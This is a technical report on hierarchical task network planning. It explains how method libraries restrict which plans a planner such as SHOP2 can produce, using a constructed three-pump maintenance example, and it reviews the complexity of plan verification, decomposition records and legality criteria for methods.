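# Confining an AI planner to approved procedures: method libraries in hierarchical task network planning

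## How a hierarchical planner builds a plan from methods

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner takes a description of the current situation, a list of available basic steps and a statement of what its user wants done, and returns a sequence of steps to carry out. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner splits a large job into smaller jobs until only basic steps remain. It can split a job only in the ways set out in written recipes, called methods. A domain expert typically writes them, as Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) note in the textbook chapter *Learning HTN Methods*.

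A standard HTN planner can add a step to a plan only through a recipe. If no recipe leads to a course of action, the planner cannot return it, however well it would work. The method library, the full set of recipes for a domain, therefore looks like a means of control, because an organisation that has approved every recipe would seem to have approved in advance every plan the planner can produce. How much assurance this gives depends on what the recipes fix and what they leave open, and judging that requires knowing how the planner uses them.

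### States, operators and goals

HTN planning represents the world in the same way as classical planning, the simpler and better-known form. A state is a set of atoms, short statements such as "plane 1 is in Boston". Any atom missing from the set counts as false. An operator describes a basic step by its preconditions (what must be true before it), its delete list (what it makes false) and its add list (what it makes true).

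*SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003), the main paper on the University of Maryland's open-source HTN planner of the same name, gives "board" as an example of an operator. Its precondition is that the person and the plane are at the same place. It deletes the atom that puts the person at that place and adds one that puts the person in the plane. Filling in a particular person and plane turns the operator into an action.

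Actions are deterministic. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the action leads to exactly one new state:

γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A classical planning problem consists of a set of operators, an initial state and a goal, which is a formula that the final state must satisfy. A solution is any sequence of actions that ends in a state that satisfies the goal, provided each action's preconditions hold when it is executed. How the sequence was produced and what else happens along the way don't matter. If the goal is for Ann to be in Paris, flying her there via Tokyo is as much a solution as a direct flight.

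### Tasks instead of goals

An HTN problem has the same kind of initial state and operators, but instead of a goal it has a set of tasks, or activities, to perform. A single operator carries out a primitive task directly, while a compound task must first be broken into smaller tasks.

*UMCP*, a 1994 paper by Erol, Hendler and Nau, gave HTN planning a formal semantics and a planning procedure that it proved sound and complete. Two of its examples show how performing a task differs from reaching a goal. Building a house differs from having one, because someone can have a house by buying it. A round trip to New York is even harder to express as a goal, because the traveller ends up where she began. A goal that described only her final position would already be true at the start, so a classical planner could satisfy it by doing nothing.

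The two kinds of problem are more sharply separated in some versions of hierarchical planning than in others. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) stresses that the name covers many different formalisms. Erol and colleagues included a third type of task, the goal task, which is to make some property true. Nau (2025) keeps it in *HTN Representation and Planning*, lecture slides for a current textbook. SHOP2, as the 2003 paper describes it, has only primitive and compound tasks.

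HTN planning is also more expressive than classical planning. Nau and colleagues point out that some problems can be written as HTN problems but not as classical ones, and according to Nau, every classical problem has an equivalent HTN problem, even when all tasks come in a fixed order. These claims apply when the person writing the problem can choose the methods freely. Once the library is fixed, the planner can use only the methods in it.

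### What a method contains

In its simplest version, a method has three parts: the compound task it applies to, a precondition that the current state must satisfy, and the subtasks that together accomplish the task. Replacing a task with the subtasks of one of its methods is called decomposition. A method may fix the whole sequence of its subtasks (total order) or leave some of it open (partial order).

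A method from the 2003 paper shows the parts at work. It comes from a simplified version of ZenoTravel, a test domain about moving people between cities by plane. In plain notation rather than SHOP2's own syntax it reads:

```
method for   transport-person(person, destination)
when         the person is in city X,
             an aircraft is in city Y, and Y is not X
subtasks     1. move-aircraft(aircraft, X)
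             2. board(person, aircraft, X)
             3. move-aircraft(aircraft, destination)
             4. debark(person, aircraft, destination)
order        exactly as listed
```

The task specifies a person and a destination but no aircraft. The planner finds one by matching the precondition against the current state, and if several aircraft fit, each gives a different way to apply the method. Subtasks can also be compound, with methods of their own. In the fuller version of the domain in Nau and colleagues' appendix, the method for move-aircraft is to fly if there is enough fuel, and otherwise to refuel and then fly.

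The method above also applies only when the aircraft is not already in the person's city. Someone had to think of and write separate cases, given in the appendix, for when the aircraft is already there and for when the person is already at the destination. In the latter case, the list of subtasks is empty.

According to Nau and colleagues, experts mostly use methods to describe the "standard operating procedures" of their field, the usual ways of getting its jobs done. They add that most people who work with HTN planners would argue that methods suit many real domains better than bare operators do, because methods are closer to the way users think about problems. This seems a fair description of how people write good libraries, and Nau still introduces methods as the few "recipes" that an experienced traveller would use instead of searching through every combination of vehicles and routes.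 But the definition of a method doesn't require an established procedure. The planner accepts anything with a task, a precondition and subtasks, whether or not anyone has ever worked that way, so a library is a set of approved procedures only if people wrote and reviewed it as one. Even the ZenoTravel library mixes procedures with instructions that serve only the planner. Its transport method ranks the aircraft by estimated travel cost so that the search tries a cheap one first, and several of its subtasks are bookkeeping entries with no counterpart at an airport.

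HTN planning dates from the mid-1970s. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) presented NOAH, a program that began with a one-step plan and filled in increasingly detailed actions. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) extended the idea in a planner called NONLIN. NOAH could not reverse a bad choice, but NONLIN could because it kept its untried alternatives.

### The SHOP2 procedure

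SHOP2, which won one of the top four awards at the 2002 International Planning Competition, keeps track of the current state s, the set T of tasks still to do (with any ordering constraints among them) and the plan P, which starts out empty. It repeats this loop:

1. If T is empty, return P.
2. Pick a task t in T that has no predecessor, meaning that no other task in T has to come before it.
3. If t is primitive, look for an action that matches t and whose preconditions hold in s. If there is none, this line of search fails. Otherwise apply the action to s, append it to the end of P and remove t from T.
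4. If t is compound, look for a method that matches t and whose precondition holds in s. If there is none, this line of search fails. Otherwise remove t from T and put the method's subtasks in its place, ahead of everything that t had to precede. The state and the plan stay as they are.

Several of these steps involve a choice. More than one task may have no predecessor, a task may have more than one method, or more than one set of objects may satisfy a method's precondition. SHOP2 takes one option and carries on. If that line of search fails, it backtracks to an earlier choice, restores the state and the task list as they were at that point, and takes another option. It reports that there is no plan only when no options remain.

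*Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2005) works through a small example. A traveller is at home with $20 and wants to get to a park eight miles away. The library has two methods for the task "travel". The first, travel by foot, requires a distance of at most two miles, so it does not apply. The second, travel by taxi, requires enough cash for the fare, which is $1.50 plus 50 cents a mile, or $5.50. The traveller has enough, so the planner replaces "travel" with three primitive subtasks: call a taxi, ride to the park, and pay the driver. The planner applies these in order. Calling brings the taxi to the house, riding takes the taxi and traveller to the park, and paying leaves the traveller with $14.50. No tasks remain, so the three actions are the plan.

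In this case the planner rejected the unsuitable method immediately because its precondition was not met. A method can also fail later. Suppose calling a taxi had the precondition that a taxi be free, and none was. The taxi method's own precondition would still have been met, since the traveller has the money, but the search would have failed one step later. SHOP2 would then have gone back to the choice of method, found no alternative, and reported failure.

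Step 2 needs one refinement. After SHOP2 applies a method, it must choose its next task from that method's subtasks, if there are any, and continue this way until it reaches an action. This is because the method's precondition should be true just before the method's first action. If the planner could switch to another task in between, an action from that task might make the precondition false.

Nau and colleagues illustrate this with two packages and two trucks. The method for transporting a package requires an available truck, and its first action reserves the truck, which makes it unavailable. If the planner chooses truck 1 for the first package, it must decompose that task down to the action that reserves truck 1 before it plans for the second package, when only truck 2 is available. Without the refinement, it could assign the same truck to both packages. The refinement protects the method's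 precondition only until that first action. After that, the planner may insert steps from other tasks between the method's remaining steps if the ordering constraints allow it, and the basic loop does not test the precondition again.

SHOP2 is sound and complete over a large class of problems. If the methods and operators can generate a solution to one of these problems, SHOP2 will generate a plan that is correct relative to the domain description. The proof concerns the search, so it would hold even if the methods in the library were bad.

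### Planning in the order of execution

SHOP2 adds each new action to the end of the plan, so it generates actions in the order they will be executed. This is called ordered task decomposition. Its main consequence is that the planner always has a complete current state, because the problem specifies the initial state in full and each added action turns one complete state into the next. When the planner checks a precondition, all earlier actions in the plan are already settled.

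Other HTN planners work differently. NONLIN built a network in which many steps had no fixed order relative to one another, so Tate lists three possible answers to whether a statement holds at a given step: definitely yes, definitely no, and undecided. The answer is undecided when another step that may change it could still fall before or after the given step. NONLIN had to work out which ordering links would decide the answer, and then whether those links conflicted with anything else in the plan. The UMCP procedure of Erol and colleagues likewise has a separate component, the critics, that finds and resolves conflicts between tasks while the plan is still incomplete.

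SHOP2 avoids most of this because it has the complete state at every point in planning and, as Nau and colleagues wrote in their 2005 article, "it's easier to reason about what is true than what might be true". Its preconditions can therefore contain arithmetic, rules of inference and calls to outside programs, as well as atoms to look up. Under one rule in the ZenoTravel domain, for example, a plane has enough fuel for a flight if its fuel level is at least the burn rate times the distance. SHOP2 can evaluate that rule immediately because the state includes a definite number for the fuel level.

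This makes it easier to write safety conditions into methods, because SHOP2 can directly test a condition about the whole site at the moment a procedure begins. However, the state it tests is calculated. In offline planning, where the plan is complete before anyone acts on it, the planner gets no direct information about whether its steps succeed. If a valve sticks, the real state no longer matches the calculated one against which the planner tested the remaining preconditions.

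### An example with three pumps

The following example is constructed. It describes no real plant and comes from no paper, and it is deliberately too small to be realistic.

A site has three pumps. Pumps A and B are running, and pump C is a spare and is off. The initial state is therefore {running(A), running(B), off(C)}. There are four operators, where p stands for any of the pumps:

| Operator | Must be true before | Makes false | Makes true |
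|---|---|---|---|
| isolate(p) | running(p) | running(p) | isolated(p) |
| service(p) | isolated(p) | nothing | serviced(p) |
| restore(p) | isolated(p) | isolated(p) | running(p) |
| start(p) | off(p) | off(p) | running(p) |

Isolating a pump means stopping it and cutting it off from the line so that a technician can open it safely. Restoring it means reconnecting and restarting it. The library holds one method, for the compound task service-pump(p). The method's precondition is running(p), and its subtasks are isolate(p), service(p) and restore(p), in that order.

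The site also requires at least one pump to be running at all times. The staff know this rule, and it may be written in a manual, but it is not in the planner's input. Neither the method nor any operator has a precondition that enforces it.

Given the single task service-pump(A), SHOP2 proceeds as follows.

| Task | What SHOP2 does | State afterwards | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| service-pump(A) | running(A) holds, so the method applies; its subtasks replace the task | running(A), running(B), off(C) | isolate(A), service(A), restore(A) |
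| isolate(A) | running(A) holds; apply the operator | isolated(A), running(B), off(C) | service(A), restore(A) |
| service(A) | isolated(A) holds; apply the operator | isolated(A), serviced(A), running(B), off(C) | restore(A) |
| restore(A) | isolated(A) holds; apply the operator | running(A), serviced(A), running(B), off(C) | none |

No tasks remain, so SHOP2 returns the plan isolate(A), service(A), restore(A). No step involved a choice, so SHOP2 had nothing to backtrack over, and this is the only plan the library allows for the task.

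Replacing the task with the goal serviced(A) gives a classical planning problem with the same operators. The shortest solution has two steps, isolate(A) and service(A), and leaves the pump cut off from the line because the goal does not require reconnecting it. Another solution starts pump C first, as a careful engineer might. SHOP2 can return neither solution. The method always includes the restoring step, and no method has start among its subtasks, so start(C) can never enter a plan.

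The plan for pump A follows the site's rule because pump B runs throughout. SHOP2 did not check this, as the preconditions it evaluated were all about pump A.

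## What counts as a sanctioned plan, and how to check one

In the pump example, the library allowed exactly one plan for service-pump(A), so a reviewer could have read it. Larger libraries allow far more plans than anyone can read. The number can even be infinite, because a method's subtasks may include the task it decomposes. An organisation that relies on its library therefore needs a test for whether the library allows a given sequence of actions. A sanctioned plan is a sequence that is both derivable, meaning that decomposing the given tasks can produce it, and executable, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when that action is reached.

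### The formal criterion

The definition is short when tasks come in a fixed order. *Task Modifiers for HTN Planning and Acting* (2022) states it recursively for a state s and a task list t₁, …, tₙ. A sequence of actions is a solution in any of these cases:

- The list is empty, and so is the sequence.
- t₁ is primitive, the first action carries it out and is applicable in s, and the remaining actions solve t₂, …, tₙ from the resulting state.
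- t₁ is compound, and some method applicable in s has subtasks that, put in place of t₁, give a list that the same sequence solves.

For service-pump(A), the compound case applies once, the primitive case applies three times, and the empty list ends the check.

Partially ordered tasks need a richer structure than a list, so *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) uses task networks. A task network is a triple (T, ≺, α), where T is a set of identifiers, ≺ is a partial order that determines which tasks must come before others, and α maps each identifier to a task name. The identifiers allow the same task to occur more than once in a network, and much of the difficulty of checking plans comes from such repetitions.

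A method's subtasks form a task network, and decomposition replaces a task t with a fresh copy of that network. Whatever had to come before t must now come before all the new tasks, and whatever had to come after t must come after all of them. Write tn → tn′ for one such replacement and tn →* tn′ for any number of them. Given an initial network tn₀ and an initial state s₀, the sequence a₁, …, aₙ is sanctioned if there is a task network tn such that:

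1. tn₀ →* tn, and tn contains only primitive tasks;
2. a₁, …, aₙ contains every task of tn exactly once, in an order that respects ≺;
3. for each i, the preconditions of aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁, and sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

A relaxed variant, HTN planning with task insertion, also accepts plans with actions that no decomposition produced. Several formalisms also require the final state to satisfy a goal, which the conditions above do not.

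Researchers disagree about whether a solution is a sequence of actions or a task network. Behnke and colleagues treat the network as the solution and require only one of its orderings to be executable. Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026), in *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy*, require every ordering to be executable. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, define the solution as the action sequence itself, which they argue makes the most sense. Under Behnke and colleagues' definition, a crew that receives a network may choose an ordering in which a step is impossible.

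The three conditions also leave out the methods' own preconditions, and planning software can differ in how it treats these, so the same library can permit different plans. The refinement to SHOP2's loop ensures that a method's precondition is true just before the method's first action. HDDL, the language the International Planning Competition uses for its HTN problems, requires only that the precondition be true at some point before that action. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) shows the effect with a robot that must ship an order and, independently, carry out maintenance on its loading bay. The shipping method requires the bay to be open, and maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. In the paper's formal version, the two jobs have five actions in total, which can be ordered in 30 ways. SHOP2 accepts 19 of these orderings, while HDDL accepts all 30, including some in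 which the robot starts shipping while the bay is closed.

The same problem could arise at the pump site if its engineers made "another pump is running" a precondition of service-pump. SHOP2 would test it immediately before each isolation. Under HDDL's reading, the tests for pumps A and B could both pass at the start, while both were running, and the plan could then isolate both. Which plans a library sanctions therefore depends on how its preconditions are read. The rest of this report uses SHOP2's reading unless otherwise stated.

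### Methods as grammar rules

Readers who know formal grammars will recognise the first condition. A grammar has rules that replace a symbol with other symbols until only words remain, and the word strings it can produce are its sentences. In an HTN library, compound tasks correspond to the replaceable symbols, actions to words, methods to rules and derivable action sequences to sentences. The pump library's method for pump A would be written:

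service-pump(A) → isolate(A) service(A) restore(A)

The likeness between HTN problems and formal grammars is exact enough to use in proofs. Behnke and colleagues use an earlier result that HTN problems with totally ordered methods translate easily into context-free grammars, whose rules replace one symbol at a time regardless of what surrounds it. Partial order takes HTN planning beyond such grammars because the steps of two unordered tasks can be interleaved, whereas each phrase in a context-free sentence occupies an unbroken stretch of words. Lin and colleagues note that, in general, the solutions of an HTN problem form a context-sensitive language, a larger class than the context-free languages.

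A grammar knows nothing about the state of the world, so derivability alone is not enough. Given the task service-pump(C), the rule above with C in place of A yields isolate(C), service(C), restore(C). That is a perfectly good sentence, but pump C is off and isolating it requires it to be running. In the other direction, isolate(A), service(A) is executable, but it is only part of a sentence. Leaving aside the methods' own preconditions, the sanctioned plans are the overlap of two sets:

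sanctioned plans = derivable sequences ∩ executable sequences

### Sanctioned plans and safe plans

Neither set depends on the site's rule that at least one pump must always be running, so a plan can be both derivable and safe, only one of the two, or neither. The plans below start from the usual state, with A and B running and C off.

| Tasks given | Plan | Derivable? | Always a pump running? |
|---|---|---|---|
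| service-pump(A) | isolate A, service A, restore A | yes | yes |
| service-pump(A) and service-pump(B), unordered | isolate A, isolate B, service A, service B, restore A, restore B | yes | no |
| service-pump(A) | start C, isolate A, service A, restore A | no | yes |
| service-pump(A) | isolate B, isolate A, service A, restore A | no | no |

All four plans are executable and end with pump A serviced and running, so a classical plan checker with the goal serviced(A) would accept all four.

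The plan that services both pumps is sanctioned because each job follows its method exactly, and the library and task list allow the jobs' steps to interleave. After the second step, neither pump is running and C is still off. Most of the other ways of interleaving the two jobs also break the rule.

The plan that starts pump C first is the most cautious of the four, since at least two pumps run throughout, but it isn't sanctioned because no method contains start(C). The plan that begins by isolating pump B fails for the same reason, since it contains a step that the given task cannot produce. The derivability test therefore rejects both a sensible precaution and a dangerous mistake. The test checks only where the steps came from, so any safety a sanctioned plan has must come from what people put into the methods, the operators and the task list.

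### How hard it is to check a plan

Plan verification is the problem of deciding whether a given action sequence is a solution to a given planning problem. A planner's program can have bugs even if its algorithm has been proved sound. Without verification, users have to trust the implementation, as Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) point out in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*. A plan also needs a fresh check if someone repairs it, shortens it or asks for a different step after planning.

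Classical plans are easy to check. The verifier starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then tests the goal. Lin and colleagues confirm that this takes polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. This holds even when the operators contain variables, because the verifier only has to match the objects named in each step to the operator's variables.

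HTN verification requires the same walk through the states, and it also requires finding a derivation. Behnke and colleagues proved in 2015 that this makes the problem NP-complete, even in a grounded model, where concrete objects have already replaced all variables. Every "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a short proof that can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds such proofs in polynomial time in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

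A short proof exists here because a derivation never needs to be very long. Some methods replace a task with one other task or with nothing, so a derivation can grow without making the plan longer. But if it does so for long enough, it must repeat itself, and one can cut out the repetition. In a grounded model, the number of decompositions needed is at most about twice the number of plan steps times the number of compound tasks.

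The proof that the problem is hard uses vertex cover, a well-known NP-complete problem. Given a graph and a number k, it asks whether k nodes can be chosen so that every edge has at least one chosen node at an end. Behnke and colleagues turn each such question into a plan to verify:

1. Each node becomes an action with no preconditions or effects.
2. Each edge becomes a compound task with two methods, one for each end. A method produces the action of the node at that end, which amounts to choosing that node to cover the edge.
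3. For each node that is to stay out of the cover there is a "leave out" task. It may pick any node, and it produces that node's action as many times as the graph has edges.
4. Filler tasks, each of which can become any one action, make up the numbers.
5. The plan to verify contains every node's action as many times as the graph has edges.

For a graph with nodes a, b and c, edges a–b and b–c, and k = 1, the plan is a, a, b, b, c, c. There are two edge tasks, two "leave out" tasks and no fillers. In the only derivation, the "leave out" tasks produce both a's and both c's, and the edge tasks produce the two b's, so node b is a cover. In general, leaving out a node uses up all its actions, so no edge task can have produced one of them. The plan is therefore derivable exactly when a cover of size k exists, which means that a fast verifier could be used to solve vertex cover fast.

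This construction has no preconditions, effects, ordering constraints or recursion, so the difficulty comes entirely from working out which task produced which step. Lin and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even when the initial tasks are all primitive, leaving nothing to decompose, but are only partially ordered.

If the initial tasks and the subtasks of every method are totally ordered, the check takes polynomial time because it amounts to parsing with a context-free grammar. A standard parser fills in a table that records, for each task and each unbroken stretch of the plan, whether the task can produce exactly that stretch. It starts with single steps and joins shorter stretches into longer ones. A plan of 100 steps has only 5,050 stretches. This works because total ordering keeps all the steps of a task next to each other. When tasks can interleave, the steps of one task may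 be scattered, and the table might need an entry for any of the plan's 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of steps.

The initial tasks must be totally ordered too, which is easy to overlook. The pump library's only method is totally ordered, but a supervisor who requests service-pump(A) and service-pump(B) without specifying their order creates a partially ordered problem. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) studied networks of this shape, in which the steps within each chain are ordered but the chains are not ordered relative to each other, in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*. Verification is NP-complete for these networks even when there are only two kinds of action and neither has preconditions or effects.

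Their positive result is more useful to a site that runs few jobs at a time. If a constant bounds the number of chains, verification takes polynomial time. The algorithm goes through the plan and records which combinations of progress along the chains could explain the steps so far. Two jobs of three steps each have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, while ten such jobs have about a million. The result extends to compound tasks if constants also bound the number of initial compound tasks, the size of the methods and the depth of decomposition. The verifier doesn't need this algorithm for the two pumps, since isolate(A) can only belong to the job on pump A. Verification is hard when many jobs use identically named steps.

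### Models that keep their variables

People write one method for service-pump(p) and let software fill in the pumps to produce a grounded model. The model they write, with its variables still in place, is called lifted, and it can be exponentially smaller than the grounded version. Lauer and colleagues showed that checking a concrete plan against a lifted model is EXPTIME-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask. These results hold even if the methods are totally ordered, although total order makes checking much easier in grounded models.

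Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. A compound task with many parameters can store the entire memory of a simple computer, one parameter per memory cell, and each decomposition can carry out one step of the computation. If the computation succeeds, the last method produces a single action, which is the plan to verify. Checking this one-step plan therefore means finding out whether a possibly very long computation succeeds. Every method in this construction has exactly one subtask, so ordering constraints have no effect.

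Without empty methods, the verifier never has to keep track of more tasks than the plan has steps, because decomposition never reduces the number of tasks. Empty methods remove that limit, because any number of tasks can appear during the derivation and then disappear. Lauer and colleagues found that 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains in the 2023 planning competition, and 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones, had no empty methods. SHOP2's ZenoTravel library has one, for a passenger who is already at the destination.

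| Model | Restriction | Complexity of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, grounded or lifted | none | polynomial |
| HTN, grounded | initial tasks and methods totally ordered | polynomial |
| HTN, grounded | none | NP-complete |
| HTN, lifted | no empty methods | PSPACE-complete |
| HTN, lifted | none | EXPTIME-complete |

These classes describe the worst case over all possible libraries, so a particular library may still be easy to check. A PSPACE-complete problem needs only a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably requires exponential time on some inputs. The number of filled-in versions of a task grows as the number of objects raised to the power of the number of parameters. A task with one parameter and three pumps has three versions, while a task with four parameters and 50 objects has more than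 six million. An organisation can expect checking to be routine if it keeps its parameters few and its methods non-empty and totally ordered, and supplies its tasks in a fixed order.

When checking is difficult, a verifier may run out of time before it determines whether the plan is sanctioned. A site that uses the method library as a safeguard would then have to reject the plan.

### What a decomposition record adds

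The hard part is finding a derivation, so the planner could output one with the plan. How much this helps depends on what the planner records. Behnke and colleagues (2015) considered a verifier that receives a list of the applied decompositions. The problem remains NP-complete, even if the plan is known to be executable.

The list lets the verifier rebuild the final task network, but the identifiers in that network are new, so nothing links them to the steps of the plan. If several tasks have the same name, the verifier must still match each task to a step while respecting all the ordering constraints. Behnke and colleagues prove that this matching problem is NP-complete for partially ordered plans by a reduction from subgraph isomorphism, the problem of finding one graph inside another. Lin and colleagues' result on primitive initial tasks covers plans that are sequences.

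A full decomposition record closes this gap by tying each primitive task to a numbered step of the plan. For the unsafe plan that services both pumps, it would look like this:

```
plan     1 isolate(A)    2 isolate(B)    3 service(A)
         4 service(B)    5 restore(A)    6 restore(B)

record   service-pump(A)   method for service-pump, p = A   steps 1, 3, 5
         service-pump(B)   method for service-pump, p = B   steps 2, 4, 6
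```

With two jobs on the same pump, a plain list would show only that the planner had used the method twice with p = A. The step numbers settle which isolate(A) belongs to which job. Given such a record, the verifier no longer has to search:

1. Compare the tasks at the top of the record with the tasks originally given.
2. For each compound task, look up the named method in the library and confirm that the recorded subtasks are the ones it prescribes, with the variables filled in consistently.
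3. Confirm that each step of the plan belongs to exactly one primitive task of the same name, and that no primitive task lacks a step.
4. For each ordering constraint, confirm that all steps of the earlier task come before all steps of the later one.
5. Run the plan from the initial state, testing each action's preconditions at its turn and each method's precondition immediately before its first action.

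This takes time polynomial in the combined size of the library, the plan and the record. A planner such as SHOP2 already has the necessary information when it chooses its methods, so keeping the record takes little extra work. A wrong record can make the verifier reject a sanctioned plan, but it can't make the verifier accept an unsanctioned one, because the verifier tests every entry against the library. In the example, the record correctly passes, since the plan is sanctioned and the one-pump rule is not part of the test.

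Records are not always short. If every sanctioned plan for a lifted model had a short proof that could be checked quickly, the verification problem would be in NP, and NP would then equal PSPACE, which few researchers believe. Long records arise in problems like the simulated computer, where an enormous derivation ends in a tiny plan. They should not arise in a maintenance library whose tasks lead to actions within a few levels.

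A record is also useful when someone edits a plan. Togarepi and colleagues represent a solution as a set of actions, an ordering and a decomposition tree, which serves as the record. They use the tree to remove unnecessary ordering constraints so that steps can run in parallel. Their simpler algorithm keeps an ordering between two actions only if a method requires it or the actions interfere with each other. On 71 competition problems, their techniques removed about a tenth of the ordering constraints on average.

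The same rule would make a safe plan for the pumps unsafe. Suppose the planner schedules all of the job on pump A before the job on pump B. No method requires that order, and actions on different pumps share no atoms, so the algorithm would drop every constraint between the jobs. Every ordering the remaining constraints allow is still sanctioned, but a crew could now isolate both pumps at once.

### Verifiers in practice

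If a plan comes without a record, the verifier has to search for one. *This Is a Solution! (... but Is It though?)* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2017) introduced the first verifier for HTN plans. It searches using a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The paper treats executability as a separate problem and leaves it to existing tools for classical plans.

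The formula describes a decomposition tree in layers, with the initial tasks at the top and the plan at the bottom. Variables stand for statements such as "task t is at position p in layer l" or "method m applies here", and constraints make each layer follow from the one above according to the library. If the solver finds values that satisfy the constraints, those values describe a decomposition tree, so a successful check also reconstructs the missing record.

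The formula needs a maximum number of layers, and a limit that is too low would make the verifier reject good plans. The limit from the 2015 proof is safe but much higher than necessary. In Monroe, a large test domain from research on recognising plans, it reached 11,032 layers for some problems. Behnke and colleagues found that, when no task can lead back to itself, the longest chain of tasks in which each can produce the next also gives a safe limit. For Monroe, that limit was never more than 8. Without such reductions, many of the formulas would have had over a billion clauses.

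They tested the verifier on 101 problems from five domains, with plans of up to a few dozen steps:

| Plans tested | How they were made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 101 solutions | by planning | all confirmed in under 451 seconds, all but four within 100 |
| 505 random plans | random applicable actions, same length as the solution | 500 rejected, each in under 120 seconds; the other five turned out to be solutions |
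| Near-solutions, five per problem | one action of a solution replaced at random | all rejected, most in under 300 seconds, the slowest in 1,123 |

The near-solutions are the most instructive for anyone who wants to use a library as a control, because a plan with one altered step looks just like them. They were also the slowest to check. Nineteen minutes is acceptable for a maintenance plan drawn up the day before, but not for one that has to change during the work. These times come from a solver and hardware from 2017, so they show that verification was feasible then but are a poor guide to how fast it could be now.

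Other verifiers use parsing, working upwards from the plan's actions and grouping steps into tasks, as in the table described earlier. Lin and colleagues describe several parsing verifiers for totally ordered problems as efficient, which fits the polynomial bound. Barták and colleagues' 2020 parsing verifier handles partial order and works directly on the lifted model. Lauer and colleagues report that it was the only one to do so, that it takes exponential time, and that experiments suggest the approach does better on a grounded model.

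A third approach uses an HTN planner to verify the plan. The software rewrites the HTN problem so that the given plan is the only one that can result, then runs the planner to see whether the rewritten problem has a solution. In Lauer and colleagues' version for lifted models, a counter tracks the current step, each action leaves a mark recording the step at which it occurred, and the goal requires exactly the marks that the given plan would leave. For the plan that starts pump C first, the goal would require start(C) at the first step, and the planner would report failure because no method supplies that action. This approach benefits from every improvement in planners, but the check is less independent. Behnke and colleagues wanted a verifier whose algorithm was not a planner, so that researchers could check planners with a separate technique. If the same planner produces a plan and then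 checks it, one bug could affect both results.

Verifiers also treat method preconditions differently. The 2017 verifier works with methods that have none. Behnke and colleagues considered this no real restriction because each precondition can be moved into an extra checking action at the start of its method. Oates shows that under partial order this gives HDDL's weaker interpretation of preconditions, so such a verifier can accept plans that SHOP2 would never produce. Barták and colleagues' parser uses SHOP2's interpretation directly. Oates also gives a translation that preserves SHOP2's interpretation for planners that don't support method preconditions. Each checking action takes a lock, and no unrelated action can occur until the method's first action releases it. The translated problem is only polynomially larger than the original, and the same technique should help verifiers that work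 by calling a planner.

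## What makes a single method correct

Plan verification tests a plan against the library, so it cannot find a mistake in the library itself. Suppose the engineer who wrote the pump site's only method had forgotten its last step:

```
method for   service-pump(p)
when         running(p)
subtasks     1. isolate(p)
             2. service(p)
order        exactly as listed
```

Given service-pump(A), SHOP2 now returns isolate(A), service(A) and leaves pump A cut off from the line. The plan is derivable and executable, and its decomposition record would pass every test. A classical planner finds the same two-step plan for the goal serviced(A). The original library excluded that plan only because the method's author remembered to include restore.

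SHOP2 cannot detect the omission because a compound task in standard HTN planning is only a name. The planner can calculate what isolate(A) changes because the operator isolate has effects, but the task service-pump has no meaning apart from its methods. SHOP2 would also accept a method with no subtasks, and the plan for servicing pump A would then be empty.

### A sound planner with a faulty library

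According to Nau and colleagues, the team behind SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, wrote its domain descriptions for the 2000 planning competition entirely by hand and made mistakes in two of them. SHOP then found incorrect solutions to some problems in those domains, and the judges disqualified it from both.

SHOP's soundness proof cannot show that SHOP's description of the domain matches the competition's. The competition defined the domain with a set of operators in PDDL, the standard language for classical planning problems, so a plan could be correct under SHOP's description but wrong under those operators. A site that writes its own library has no such reference to check against unless someone separately states what each task is supposed to achieve.

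While developing SHOP2, the team wrote a program that translates PDDL operators into SHOP2's notation. Its output was not enough for efficient planning, and people still had to add the domain knowledge by hand. Nau and colleagues claim only that the translator provides a correct starting point. At the pump site, it could translate the operators isolate, service, restore and start without errors, but an engineer would still have to write the method for service-pump and could leave restore out of it.

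### Declaring what a task should achieve

One remedy is to give the compound task its own preconditions and effects, like an operator's, and to check every method against them. For service-pump(p), the precondition would be running(p) and the effects serviced(p) and running(p). Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding whether a method fits the task's preconditions and effects. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) compares these rules, which it calls legality criteria.

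Some of the criteria use causal links. A causal link records that one step makes a condition true for another step, and it forbids any step in between from undoing that condition. In the original service-pump method, isolate supplies the condition isolated(p) to both service and restore. The paper examines four criteria in detail:

- **Downward compatibility** is the weakest. Each declared precondition must be a precondition of some step, with no causal link inside the method already supplying it. Each declared effect must be an effect of some step.
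- **Young, Pollack and Moore (1994)** also want chains of causal links that connect the declared preconditions with the declared effects, so that every precondition contributes to an effect and every effect depends on a precondition.
- **Yang (1990)** requires that some step produce each declared effect and that no other step can undo it afterwards. Some step must also need each declared precondition before any other step could have supplied it. If one step destroys a condition that a later step needs, a third step must restore it in between.
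- **Biundo and Schattenberg (2001)** require, in the version that Bercher and colleagues adapted, that every possible first step need the declared preconditions. Whenever the method is executable from a state that satisfies those preconditions, it must end in a state where all the declared effects hold. There must also be at least one state from which the method is executable without help from other tasks.

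The table applies the four criteria to the original method for pump A and to four faulty ones. It assumes that the author has drawn all the causal links the steps allow, and it leaves out impossible states, such as a pump being both running and off.

| Steps of the method | Downward compatibility | Young et al. | Yang | Biundo and Schattenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isolate A, service A, restore A | accept | accept | accept | accept |
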